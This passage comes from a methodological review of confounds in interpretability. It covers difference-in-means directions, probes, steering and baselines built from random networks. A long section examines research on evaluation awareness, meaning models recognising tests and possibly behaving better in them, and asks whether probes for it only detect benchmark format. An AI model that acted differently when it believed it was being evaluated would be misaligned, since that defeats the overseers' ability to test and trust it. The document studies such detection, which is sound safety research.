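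Holding out whole topics is stricter than holding out random examples, but it removes only the confounds tied to topic. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used stories written to convey one of twelve emotions without naming it. Instead of a language model's activations, he averaged static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur together. Directions computed from these averages separated each emotion from the others on unseen topics with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Stories about grief share vocabulary whatever their topic. A high score on unseen topics is therefore not enough to show that a language model has more than this word co-occurrence information. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models have nothing more, and they did clearly better in several of his comparisons.

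### How many contrasts are needed

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the limiting case in *Position*. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can identify either separately. In the notation above, v = f_sentiment + f_topic, and any split of v into two parts fits the data equally well.

A second contrast can show how to divide v. In the uncertainty example, leave hard topics aside and suppose that the classes are equally large. The team can regroup the same answers by whether they contain hedging words. Of the hedged answers, 80% are incorrect, compared with 20% of the others. The two contrasts are then

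v₁ (incorrect − correct) = f_error + 0.6 f_hedging

v₂ (hedged − not hedged) = 0.6 f_error + f_hedging

and solving for the error vector gives

f_error = (v₁ − 0.6 v₂) / 0.64

Separating K properties generally takes at least K linearly independent contrasts, meaning that no contrast's list of Δ values is a weighted sum of the others'. If every incorrect answer were hedged and no correct one were, both equations would read f_error + f_hedging, and regrouping would add nothing. Nearly complete overlap is also a problem. If 95% of incorrect answers and 5% of correct ones were hedged, the divisor would fall from 0.64 to 0.19, which would magnify sampling errors in v₁ and v₂ more than three times as much.

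The calculation requires a complete list of the properties and a label for each one. Without labels, the data have to be more varied. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that if the changes between paired texts span the space of all the concepts that vary, an analyst can recover the concepts, but only up to an unknown linear mixture. To undo the mixture, the analyst also needs sparsity and more diverse pairs. For each concept, some pairs must leave it fixed, and together those pairs must change every other concept.

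In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on activations to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. It cleanly separated the answers to held-out questions. But when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a few reversed answers to the conversation, the classifier scored the non-factual answers as more factual. The original data had no contrast between factual answers and the answers the model was expected to give, so the classifier may have tracked which answer was expected. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, which gave the classifier examples where the factual answer was not the expected one.

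### Using a dataset for a different distinction

If the classes in the invented team's correctness data had differed only in error, the direction would have been f_error, and nobody would have found a cluster of hedged answers at one end. The evidence for the uncertainty claim therefore comes from an imbalance that a careful study of correctness would have removed.

Nobody balanced the data for the new distinction either. A team comparing correct with incorrect answers has no reason to match confident and unconfident answers for topic, length and correctness, as a team studying confidence would try to do. It may not even have recorded how confident the model was.

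A dataset that is large enough for the original question may also have very few examples in the subgroups needed to answer a new one. Suppose there are 500 incorrect and 500 correct answers, with the percentages in the table, and that hedging is unrelated to topic within each class. To learn whether hedging changes the score when correctness and topic stay the same, the team could compare hedged with unhedged correct answers on hard topics. It would have only 25 hedged answers and 100 unhedged ones. If the scores vary equally, an average over 25 answers has a standard error about 4.5 times as large as an average over 500.

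Choosing a label by reading the extremes makes this problem worse. The properties that stand out there contribute most to the scores because they differ in frequency between the classes and have long vectors. In the example, the team was likely to notice hedging because it was the largest confound. The same concern applies to any label chosen this way, including evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

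"I don't know" replies fell at the extreme of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' correctness direction. These replies counted as incorrect, so whatever distinguished the questions that prompted them could have entered the direction. The wording of the replies can't be the cause, because the activations came before the replies. The replies were also only occasional, so they probably contributed little to the direction, and their extreme position needs some further explanation. The model may have had low confidence, but the questions might also have been about unusually obscure subjects. The correctness labels alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

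### Where the additive model breaks down

The derivation assumed that each property adds the same vector in every input. If hedging is encoded differently in correct and incorrect answers, the sum must include an extra vector for answers that are both hedged and incorrect. The difference in means then also depends on how often the properties occur together, and K contrasts are no longer enough for K properties.

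If the model adds a constant vector for the property, the differences within matched pairs should all point roughly the same way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this agreement for 36 datasets of binary-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable on datasets with higher agreement. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a single direction approximates the behaviour badly. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that the local steering direction for eight concepts, including power-seeking and sadness, changed from one region of activation space to another.

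The vector's meaning can change within a conversation, even after one confound has been removed. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a published conversation about machine consciousness to a model and measured its activations along the improved factuality direction, the one trained with the opposite-day prompts. Scores stayed fairly stable for basic science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

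These failures do not make a post-hoc interpretation more credible. When the vectors vary with context, the difference in means averages over the contexts in the dataset and may not describe any of them well.

### Matched pairs, balancing and projection

One way to reduce confounding is to use matched pairs, in which two inputs are identical except for the property of interest. Everything they share cancels when the researcher subtracts one activation from the other. This works only if the edit changes nothing else. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) steer image generators by adding directions to the encoded text prompt. An "age" direction from pairs such as "a young woman" and "an old man" also changed the gender of the person in the image. They obtained a cleaner direction by using "person" in both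 prompts and averaging only over the tokens for "young" and "old".

The age contrast was easy to repair because one can replace the age word and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Correctness is harder to isolate because, even if a researcher writes a right and a wrong answer to the same question in the same style, the model might process her wrong answer differently from its own mistakes. Xenos and colleagues point out that even careful pairs can differ systematically in topic, style, format or length.

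Balancing makes a nuisance property equally common in both classes, which sets its Δ to zero, but it works only for properties the researcher has thought of and labeled. If the team balances hedging words but not topics, the contributions to v become 1.0 for error, 0 for hedging and 1.0 for hard topics, and the cosine with error rises only from 0.44 to 0.71. Balancing every combination of hedging and topic would leave 200 of the 1,000 answers, because the rarest combinations contain 25 each. The team would also have to assume that those rare answers are otherwise typical. If the claim is about uncertainty and the model hedges because it is uncertain, balancing hedging may also remove part of the uncertainty signal. A crossed design, with correct and incorrect answers in both hedged and plain wording, at least makes each effect measurable.

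If the confound is labeled, a method can also use the few examples that break the correlation. Karlekar and colleagues fit a shared direction jointly within simple and complex sentences, plus a correction for each type. When the correlation was reversed, the shared direction reached 84.5% accuracy in GPT-2, compared with 6.0% for the difference in means. In Gemma it reached 68.5%, but adding the sentence-type correction lowered accuracy to 12.8%, so allowing a concept's vector to vary with context can reintroduce the confound.

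Projection removes a nuisance direction after the fact, using the same subtraction as directional ablation. It works well if researchers know the nuisance direction. When Xenos and colleagues subtracted the known topic direction from their skewed one, the steering score recovered from 0.306 to 0.583. Usually researchers have to estimate the nuisance direction, and each method of estimating it relies on its own assumption.

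Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. According to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), they found that confounds unrelated to emotion could influence the raw directions. They therefore projected out the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts, using enough of them to explain half the variance. This assumes that the confounds also vary in neutral text and that emotion does not lie along the same directions. Vocabulary typical of sad stories would largely survive the projection. Barenholtz applied the same step to his static word vectors and still obtained the AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88.

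Another option is to train a probe for the nuisance property and project out the probe's direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can damage the representation of the target property. In their example, gender is the nuisance property and profession is the target. If the two correlate in the training data, a gender probe can give weight to profession features even when gender features alone would make it perfectly accurate, because the profession features widen the margin between the classes. Projecting out the probe's direction then also removes some information about profession.

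The uncertainty example shows how much the damage from projection depends on how strongly each feature is encoded. With only error and hedging as features, projecting v₂ out of v₁ leaves a direction whose cosine with error is 0.98. If we swap the vector lengths, so that error has length 3 and hedging has length 1, v₁ has a cosine of 0.98 with error before projection. Projection lowers it to 0.49 because v₂ is now mostly error. Subtracting 0.6 v₂, as in the earlier equation, recovers the error vector in both cases, but this requires knowing the Δ values.

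Projecting out possible shortcuts is a safer way to test a steering direction than to correct it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) projected twelve directions for possible shortcuts out of two kinds of steering direction. Those based on task instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, and those based on the model's own choices kept 74%. The large drop suggests that the instruction-based directions relied on shortcuts, mainly cues about quantity, although the projection may also have removed something relevant. The 74% is evidence that the twelve shortcuts are not the main explanation for the choice-based directions' effect, but it is not evidence against other shortcuts.

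Finally, a researcher can force the directions for different concepts to be perpendicular. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, using celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so the directions for the two were similar. Penalizing overlap made the directions almost perpendicular with little loss in AUROC. Too strong a penalty is likely to produce random perpendicular directions. The method also assumes that the model's own vectors for the concepts are perpendicular, which correlated photographs cannot establish. Even nearly perpendicular directions can have overlapping effects. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the directions for five traits, including autonomy and persistence, had pairwise cosines of at most 0.086, yet steering along one of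 them also changed behaviour associated with the others.

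## Interpretations of contrastive datasets that were put to the test

A difference in means mixes every property that differs between its two classes, so an interpretation of it needs a test in which those properties vary independently. Researchers have run such tests on several published or tempting interpretations. The original measurements usually held up, but the interpretations often failed or had to be narrowed.

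### Evaluation awareness and benchmark format

Evaluation awareness matters for AI safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in deployment (ordinary use). Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They built a probe from yes and no answers to questions such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation. On a set of evaluation and deployment prompts, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone reached 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than just spurious correlations. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in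 Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 models and reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size.

The comparison with length and special characters rules out only those two cues. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it misclassified some real users' math questions as tests. Both observations suggest that such probes may instead detect the format of a benchmark, such as a question followed by four lettered options.

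Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this rival on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study crosses two properties. One is context: whether a prompt serves to test a model or to get help from it. The other is format: whether the prompt follows a rigid benchmark template or is free-form. This gives four cells:

- Evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are standard sets of exam questions and math word problems.
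- Casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT.
- Casual evaluation prompts were the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
- Deployment prompts in benchmark format were ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Devbunova left out messages that fitted no template.

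The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters, and the ShareGPT messages had a median of 113. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark prompts into 30 length bands and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each, which left two sets of 1,076 prompts with closely matching lengths.

Some multiple-choice rewrites at first contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in. A probe trained on the usual contrast classified 55–70% of the rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote ShareGPT messages in an academic tone but kept them free-form, and the probe classified almost none of those as evaluation. So neither formal language nor rewriting by itself explains the high figure for the multiple-choice versions.

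Devbunova compared two logistic-regression probes, both reading the activation at the last token. The standard probe learned from the usual contrast only, benchmark evaluation against casual deployment. The paired probe learned from all four cells. At layer 24, they classified the following shares of prompts as evaluation:

| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
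| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual | MuTual, first line | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications matched the prompt's format in every cell. Judged only on the first and third rows, which show the contrast it was trained on, it would have looked like a nearly perfect detector of evaluation. In all five layers that Devbunova reports, it classified between 94.3% and 94.6% of the rewritten deployment prompts as evaluation.

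Given these numbers, the usual contrast no longer supports the claim, but the model may still be aware that it is being tested. Users seldom type four lettered options, so a model could reasonably infer a test from the format, and a probe that detected this inference would produce much the same table. Devbunova claims only that probes trained on the usual contrast fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that it is absent.

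### What the paired probe learned

Devbunova writes that the paired probe "successfully learns the underlying concept", but a serious alternative explanation is that it detects only whether a prompt derives from ShareGPT. Every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT, in both formats, and no evaluation prompt does. A probe that detected only this difference would classify 100%, 100%, 0% and 0% of the prompts in the four cells as evaluation, as would a perfect detector of context. The held-out prompts come from the same sources, so testing on them cannot distinguish the two explanations.

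The casual evaluation cell is the weakest of the four. Devbunova kept only the first line of each MuTual dialogue, discarding the question that made the dialogue a test. Little in these lines suggests an evaluation, yet the paired probe classified all of them as evaluation. They are also shorter than the ShareGPT messages, because Devbunova matched lengths only in the standard contrast. The probe could have used their length, topics or style of speech.

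Devbunova also ran both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. The paired probe classified none of the 920 prompts as evaluation. Researchers assembled all of them for testing and took none from ShareGPT, so a detector of context and a detector of ShareGPT should both have classified them as evaluation. The probe may have learned something narrower, such as a resemblance to the particular datasets in the evaluation cells. Harmful requests look like something a real user could send, but so do lines from MuTual, so this probably doesn't explain the result.

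The paper acknowledges that some cells are proxies and that it tested only linear probes on a single model. It does not test the paired probe on data that would separate source from context, such as benchmark questions rewritten as casual requests.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested Devbunova's prompts on more models but kept the same sources. They first had 32 models classify the prompts themselves, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.622. The paired probe had separated the cells almost perfectly using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations, but the model itself reached only 0.491, so it did not use whatever the probe detected when asked directly.

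They then built directions from separate contrastive prompts, following Nguyen and colleagues, and tested them on Devbunova's prompts in ten Gemma models. At the best layer, the AUROC ranged from 0.631 to 0.752. This is better evidence than the paired probe's accuracy, because the directions came from other data. But the best of 25 to 47 layers will score well partly by chance, and the averages across layers were only 0.459 to 0.601. Source and context also still overlap.

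An exploratory analysis by Nayan and colleagues suggests how a probe could separate the four cells without detecting evaluation. In Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, one sparse-autoencoder feature had a mean activation of 23.1 on evaluation prompts and 15.9 on deployment prompts. Broken down by cell, the difference came entirely from the MuTual lines:

| Prompts | First feature | Second feature | First + 3 × second |
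|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | 1.6 | 12.3 | 38.5 |
| Evaluation, casual | 44.6 | 0.04 | 44.7 |
| Deployment, casual | 13.8 | 1.0 | 16.8 |
| Deployment, benchmark | 2.7 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| Deployment, casual, in formal language | 46.6 | 1.1 | 49.9 |

The last column is calculated from their averages. A cutoff of 25 puts the averages of Devbunova's four cells on the correct sides, although neither feature is high for evaluation prompts in both formats. In the last row, however, ordinary user messages in formal language score higher than either kind of evaluation prompt, which shows that the combination does not track whether a prompt is an evaluation. Devbunova's probe was applied to a different model and may not have worked this way, but the example shows that a probe trained on all four cells need not find one property that the evaluation cells share.

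Nayan and colleagues are more optimistic about probes on other data. They used questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which asks models what stage of their development or use a text comes from. Rewriting the prompts lowered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the model represents evaluation independently of format. But the rewrites in this comparison added instructions before or after the prompts, so other differences between the two classes could have remained.

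The usual test data have a similar weakness. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that surface form alone largely separates the evaluation and deployment prompts used to score these probes. A direction with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial fraction of each published score. Whether scores rose or fell with model size also depended on which prompt announced the evaluation, which weakens the case for a general scaling law like the one Chaudhary and colleagues proposed.

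### Sixteen matched pairs

Researchers can also try to hold format constant instead of crossing it with context. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 matched pairs from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. Each pair has the same task but different framings, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They computed the difference in means in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and tested it on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, and they concluded that all six represent the difference between evaluation and deployment.

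Format could also explain this result, because MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge these differences but argue that, because of the matching, the direction "is unlikely to be dominated by surface-level dataset features". They did not test this. They compared the probe only with random directions, whose AUROC stayed near 0.5. That comparison shows that an arbitrary direction would not have worked, but a direction for benchmark format would also have beaten the random ones. They cite Devbunova's warning about format but did not run a crossed test.

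Their argument still has some force. The pairs do not contain the layout differences between benchmarks and chats, so those differences cannot enter the direction as they entered Devbunova's standard probe. But the model has its own associations, so the word "evaluator" may activate features for exams and formal questions, and these may also respond to the layout of a benchmark. The direction could then separate MASK from WildChat by format even if every pair were perfectly matched. The example pair also changes who the model is talking to, from a user to an AI, which is not the same as changing whether it is being tested.

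One result counts against reading the direction simply as evaluation. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the scores over all prompt tokens in Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC fell to about 0.3 in the middle and late layers. A cutoff calibrated on WildChat and two benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, gave below-chance accuracy on a third benchmark, MASK. Relative to WildChat, MASK thus lay on the opposite side from the other two benchmarks, whereas an evaluation direction should put all three on the same side. This happened in one model with one way of averaging, but a dataset-specific cue would produce this kind of reversal.

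The steering results provide separate evidence. A second language model rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly each response showed awareness of being evaluated. Steering towards the evaluation end raised the average rating by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, and had irregular effects in Qwen3-32B. Heidari and colleagues did not test random directions in this experiment. A direction built partly from the words "AI evaluator" might also make a model talk about evaluators without changing what it infers about its situation. The probe's scores also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention evaluation. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models the probe's peak correlation was lower than that of the random directions.

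The evidence still supports two findings. The direction separates MASK from WildChat at some layer of each model, and steering along it makes at least three of the four steered models mention evaluation more. Whether the direction tracks evaluation when the format changes has not been tested, but Devbunova's prompts are public and would provide a first check.

### Steering that changed the answer, not the reasoning

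Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, examined a case in which the confound was in the model's answers. Their task gives the model a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise or "contradiction" if the two conflict. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" to almost everything. It was right on 99.7% of items such as "Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice", but it missed all 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice".

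Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the mean activation for the model's failures from the mean for its successes and added the resulting vector at layer 13 of 16. When they steered only on contradiction items, accuracy on those items rose to 100%. They then tested the interpretation that the vector had repaired the model's reasoning about contradictions.

The rival interpretation is that the vector merely pushes the model towards the word "contradiction". On contradiction items, this model wrote "contradiction" when it succeeded and "entailment" when it failed, so the contrast between success and failure was also a contrast between two labels. The paper gives inconsistent accounts of what the two groups contain. One passage describes only contradiction items, and another describes successes that are mostly entailments. In both versions, success nearly coincides with a single label.

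To separate the two explanations, Yuan and Vlachos devised a cross-rule transfer test:

1. Find rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate. Here, the correct answer under these rules was always "entailment".
2. Steer the model on every item, without telling the procedure which items need help.
3. Compare accuracy before and after, and count the wrong answers that use the label the vector was supposed to restore.

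If steering repaired the model's reasoning, these answers should stay the same, but if it pushed the model towards "contradiction", many should become wrong. Steering lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% and raised the number of items labeled as contradictions from 2 to 298 out of 500. A vector built from failures on MNLI, a standard inference dataset with more natural sentences, lowered accuracy on rules the model had mastered to 35.4%.

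Other checks are consistent with the label explanation. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Steering only while it wrote the label produced the full improvement on contradictions, but steering only during the reasoning produced none. Yuan and Vlachos tried adding a constant directly to the model's score for the label, without changing its activations. On three other reasoning datasets, this gave the same accuracy as steering. On one of them, CLUTRR, steering switched the model from answering "entailment" on all 100 items to answering "contradiction" on all 100. Since half the items belonged to each class, accuracy was 50% both times.

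Yuan and Vlachos propose balancing the labels within the success and failure groups, projecting the label directions out of the vector, and adding examples with swapped labels, but they report no results for any of these corrections. They did try extracting the vector another way, using the first principal component of the activations (the direction along which they vary most). Accuracy on the mastered rules still fell, to 44.2%. This method used data with the same confound, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a better dataset would help. Balancing would also have been hard for this model, because without worked examples in the prompt it answered no contradictions correctly, which left none to put in the success group.

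The evidence comes mainly from one small model, the only one with reported results that met the 95% requirement. Qwen-3.5-9B started at 45.2% accuracy on the same rules, and its vector pushed it towards "entailment" and raised its accuracy to 74.2%. That fits a label push in the opposite direction, but it isn't a valid test because the model didn't meet the 95% requirement.

According to the paper's text, no steering strength restored contradictions without damaging entailments. But a table in the same paper lists 100% accuracy on the original mixture of items at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, and 68.3% at 1.5, the strength Yuan and Vlachos chose. If the table is right, part of the collapse came from steering too strongly.

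Even 100% accuracy on both classes would not show that steering had repaired the model. Suppose the unsteered model favours "entailment" on every example, but less strongly on contradictions than on true entailments. A constant push away from "entailment" of the right size would then correct every contradiction and leave every entailment unchanged, because it only moves the cutoff between the two answers. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower causal claim that the vector controls which label the model writes.

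### Finding knowledge without labels

An older dispute concerned a method that was supposed to find what a model knows without being given any correct answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues turned each question into a contrast pair, one version ending in "yes" and the other in "no". They first subtracted the average activation of each group, so that a probe could not simply detect which word came last. They then trained a probe to assign each version a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋, by minimising

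loss = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to both. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. It also remained accurate when prompts led a model to give wrong answers, which is evidence against the probe merely detecting the answer the model was about to give. Burns and colleagues interpreted the method as recovering the model's latent knowledge.

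Truth is not the only property that satisfies these constraints. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). Take any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a city, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise. A probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has

loss = (h + 1 − h − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

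The loss therefore cannot favour truth over the mention of a city. Despite this proof, a linear probe on real activations might still find truth first, because it can't represent every such property. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with prominent distractors. They randomly appended "banana" or "shed" to movie reviews whose sentiment the probe was supposed to find, and the probes tended to learn which word was there. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to predict her opinion.

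The accuracy that Burns and colleagues reported on their own datasets stands, but the inference from logical consistency to knowledge failed, since the method appears to find whatever consistent property is most prominent in the activations. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). They grouped similar activations and normalised each group separately, which made the probes less likely to follow distractors. They noted that their technique does not distinguish what a model knows from what it would say on behalf of someone else, so Alice's opinion remains a problem in principle.

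### BERT neurons with a different meaning in each dataset

When researchers read the highest-scoring examples in a dataset, they implicitly contrast them with the rest of the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied this practice in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), using BERT, an early language model from Google. For individual neurons, they collected the sentences with the highest activations and looked for a common pattern. A researcher who finds such a pattern might then claim that the neuron encodes a concept, such as a topic or a type of sentence.

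The rival explanation is that the pattern comes from the dataset. Any collection of text contains a small part of the possible English sentences, so the sentences furthest along a direction may resemble one another because of what the collection happens to contain. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore looked for the sentences that most activated the same neurons in several collections, including Wikipedia and books. A neuron could show one clear pattern in one collection and an unrelated one in another. The same happened with linear combinations of neurons, so looking at directions instead of single neurons did not avoid the problem.

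The patterns accurately described the top sentences in each collection, and a label limited to that collection could be correct, but they did not support a general claim about what the neuron encodes. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders still need to check several datasets. In the Gemma example above, comparing only the MuTual lines with ordinary ShareGPT messages would have shown the first feature to be three times as active on evaluation prompts, while comparing the benchmark questions with the rewritten ShareGPT messages would have shown it to be slightly more active on deployment prompts.

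## How results depend on the analyst's choices

A BERT neuron's apparent meaning depended on the text collection, but the analyst's choice of method and settings can matter as much as the data. The researcher checks for this in two ways before interpreting a pattern. She applies her method where there should be nothing to find, which gives a null baseline, and she repeats the analysis with other settings that a competent colleague might have chosen.

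### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. The usual analysis divides a scan into small cubes, or voxels, and tests whether the signal in each one differs between viewing photographs and resting. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so at a significance threshold of 0.1%, about 130 of them should look active by chance.

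In the longer journal version, Bennett and colleagues report an "active" cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. Both clusters disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests, even at lenient thresholds. They also found that about a quarter of 260 studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made no such correction.

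A dead fish cannot judge emotions, so it was clear that something was wrong even without a theory of the active voxels. The closest equivalent in interpretability is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

### Random networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than the salmon study did, where correcting for multiple comparisons was enough to remove the dead salmon's apparent brain activity. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same activations and outputs of a neural network, and no correction of that kind will choose between them. The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate computed from a limited sample of a network's behaviour, report how uncertain the estimate is, and test it against an explicit alternative.

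A random network is the simplest alternative. The researcher applies her method to the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. She then repeats the procedure on B copies of the network with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues ran this test on BERT with 20 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes trained on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, passed the test only in the middle layers. Sentiment probes probably work on random copies because a random network still preserves some information about which words it received, and a word like "awful" reveals a good deal about a review.

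With only 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a probe passes at the 5% level only if it beats every copy. The sentiment probes improved relative to the random copies in later layers, and a test with more copies might have detected a difference there. But testing 12 layers reintroduces the multiple comparisons problem. Dividing the 5% threshold by 12 to correct for this would require at least 239 copies before any layer could pass.

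The right baseline also depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe does when activations carry no information about them. Randomising all the weights shows how well it does without what the network learned. Randomising only the layers above the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) tests whether what those layers learned adds anything.

The invented team could feed its recorded questions and answers to a randomised copy of its model and compute the correctness direction again. If the hedged answers still clustered at the low end of that direction, their wording would be enough to explain the pattern. Barenholtz used static word vectors for a similar check on emotion directions.

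### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used random networks to check a common way of scoring sparse autoencoders. They made versions of open Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout or everywhere except the embeddings. They also built a control whose scores should be no better than chance, keeping the trained weights but giving every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so the model could not detect even a repeated word.

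They trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, read the passages on which each feature was most active and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in a set of passages. The AUROC of these judgements is the feature's interpretability score.

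Heap and colleagues plot the average scores without listing them, but they give details of 16 features for each version of Pythia-6.9b, two from each of eight layers. The table gives averages calculated from these features. Token spread measures how widely a feature's activity is distributed over different tokens, and is 0 for a feature that responds to only one token.

| Version of Pythia-6.9b | Interpretability score | Token spread, layers 0–8 | Token spread, layers 12–28 |
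|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Random throughout | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Control with random token vectors | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The random networks scored as high as the trained one. In a fully random network, for example, one feature responded to the word "vegetables", and its explanation scored 0.96. That explanation is accurate, but the feature only tracks which token the network received. A score of 0.85 is therefore not evidence that a network has learned a concept, because a network that has learned nothing would score as well.

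The matching scores do not show that the trained network's features are illusory, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim this. Token spread points to a real difference between the trained network and the control. In the trained network's later layers, features responded to a wider range of tokens, yet their explanations still scored 0.81 on average. The control's features also responded to a wide range of tokens, but their explanations scored no better than chance. Sixteen features are a small sample, though the graphs for the full samples show the same trend.

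The result also depends on the model and the data. Random networks scored relatively low at the smallest Pythia size, and the gap between them and trained networks narrowed as size increased. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work, on one-layer transformers and on records of chess games, in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones.

A researcher can also leave the trained network alone and randomise part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting concepts with single features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing facts, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing related ones.

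These near-ties are less damaging than they look, because some of the restricted autoencoders could still learn a lot. In the version that came closest on fact editing, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Under this rule, a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to the starting point, which is far higher than chance would produce in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

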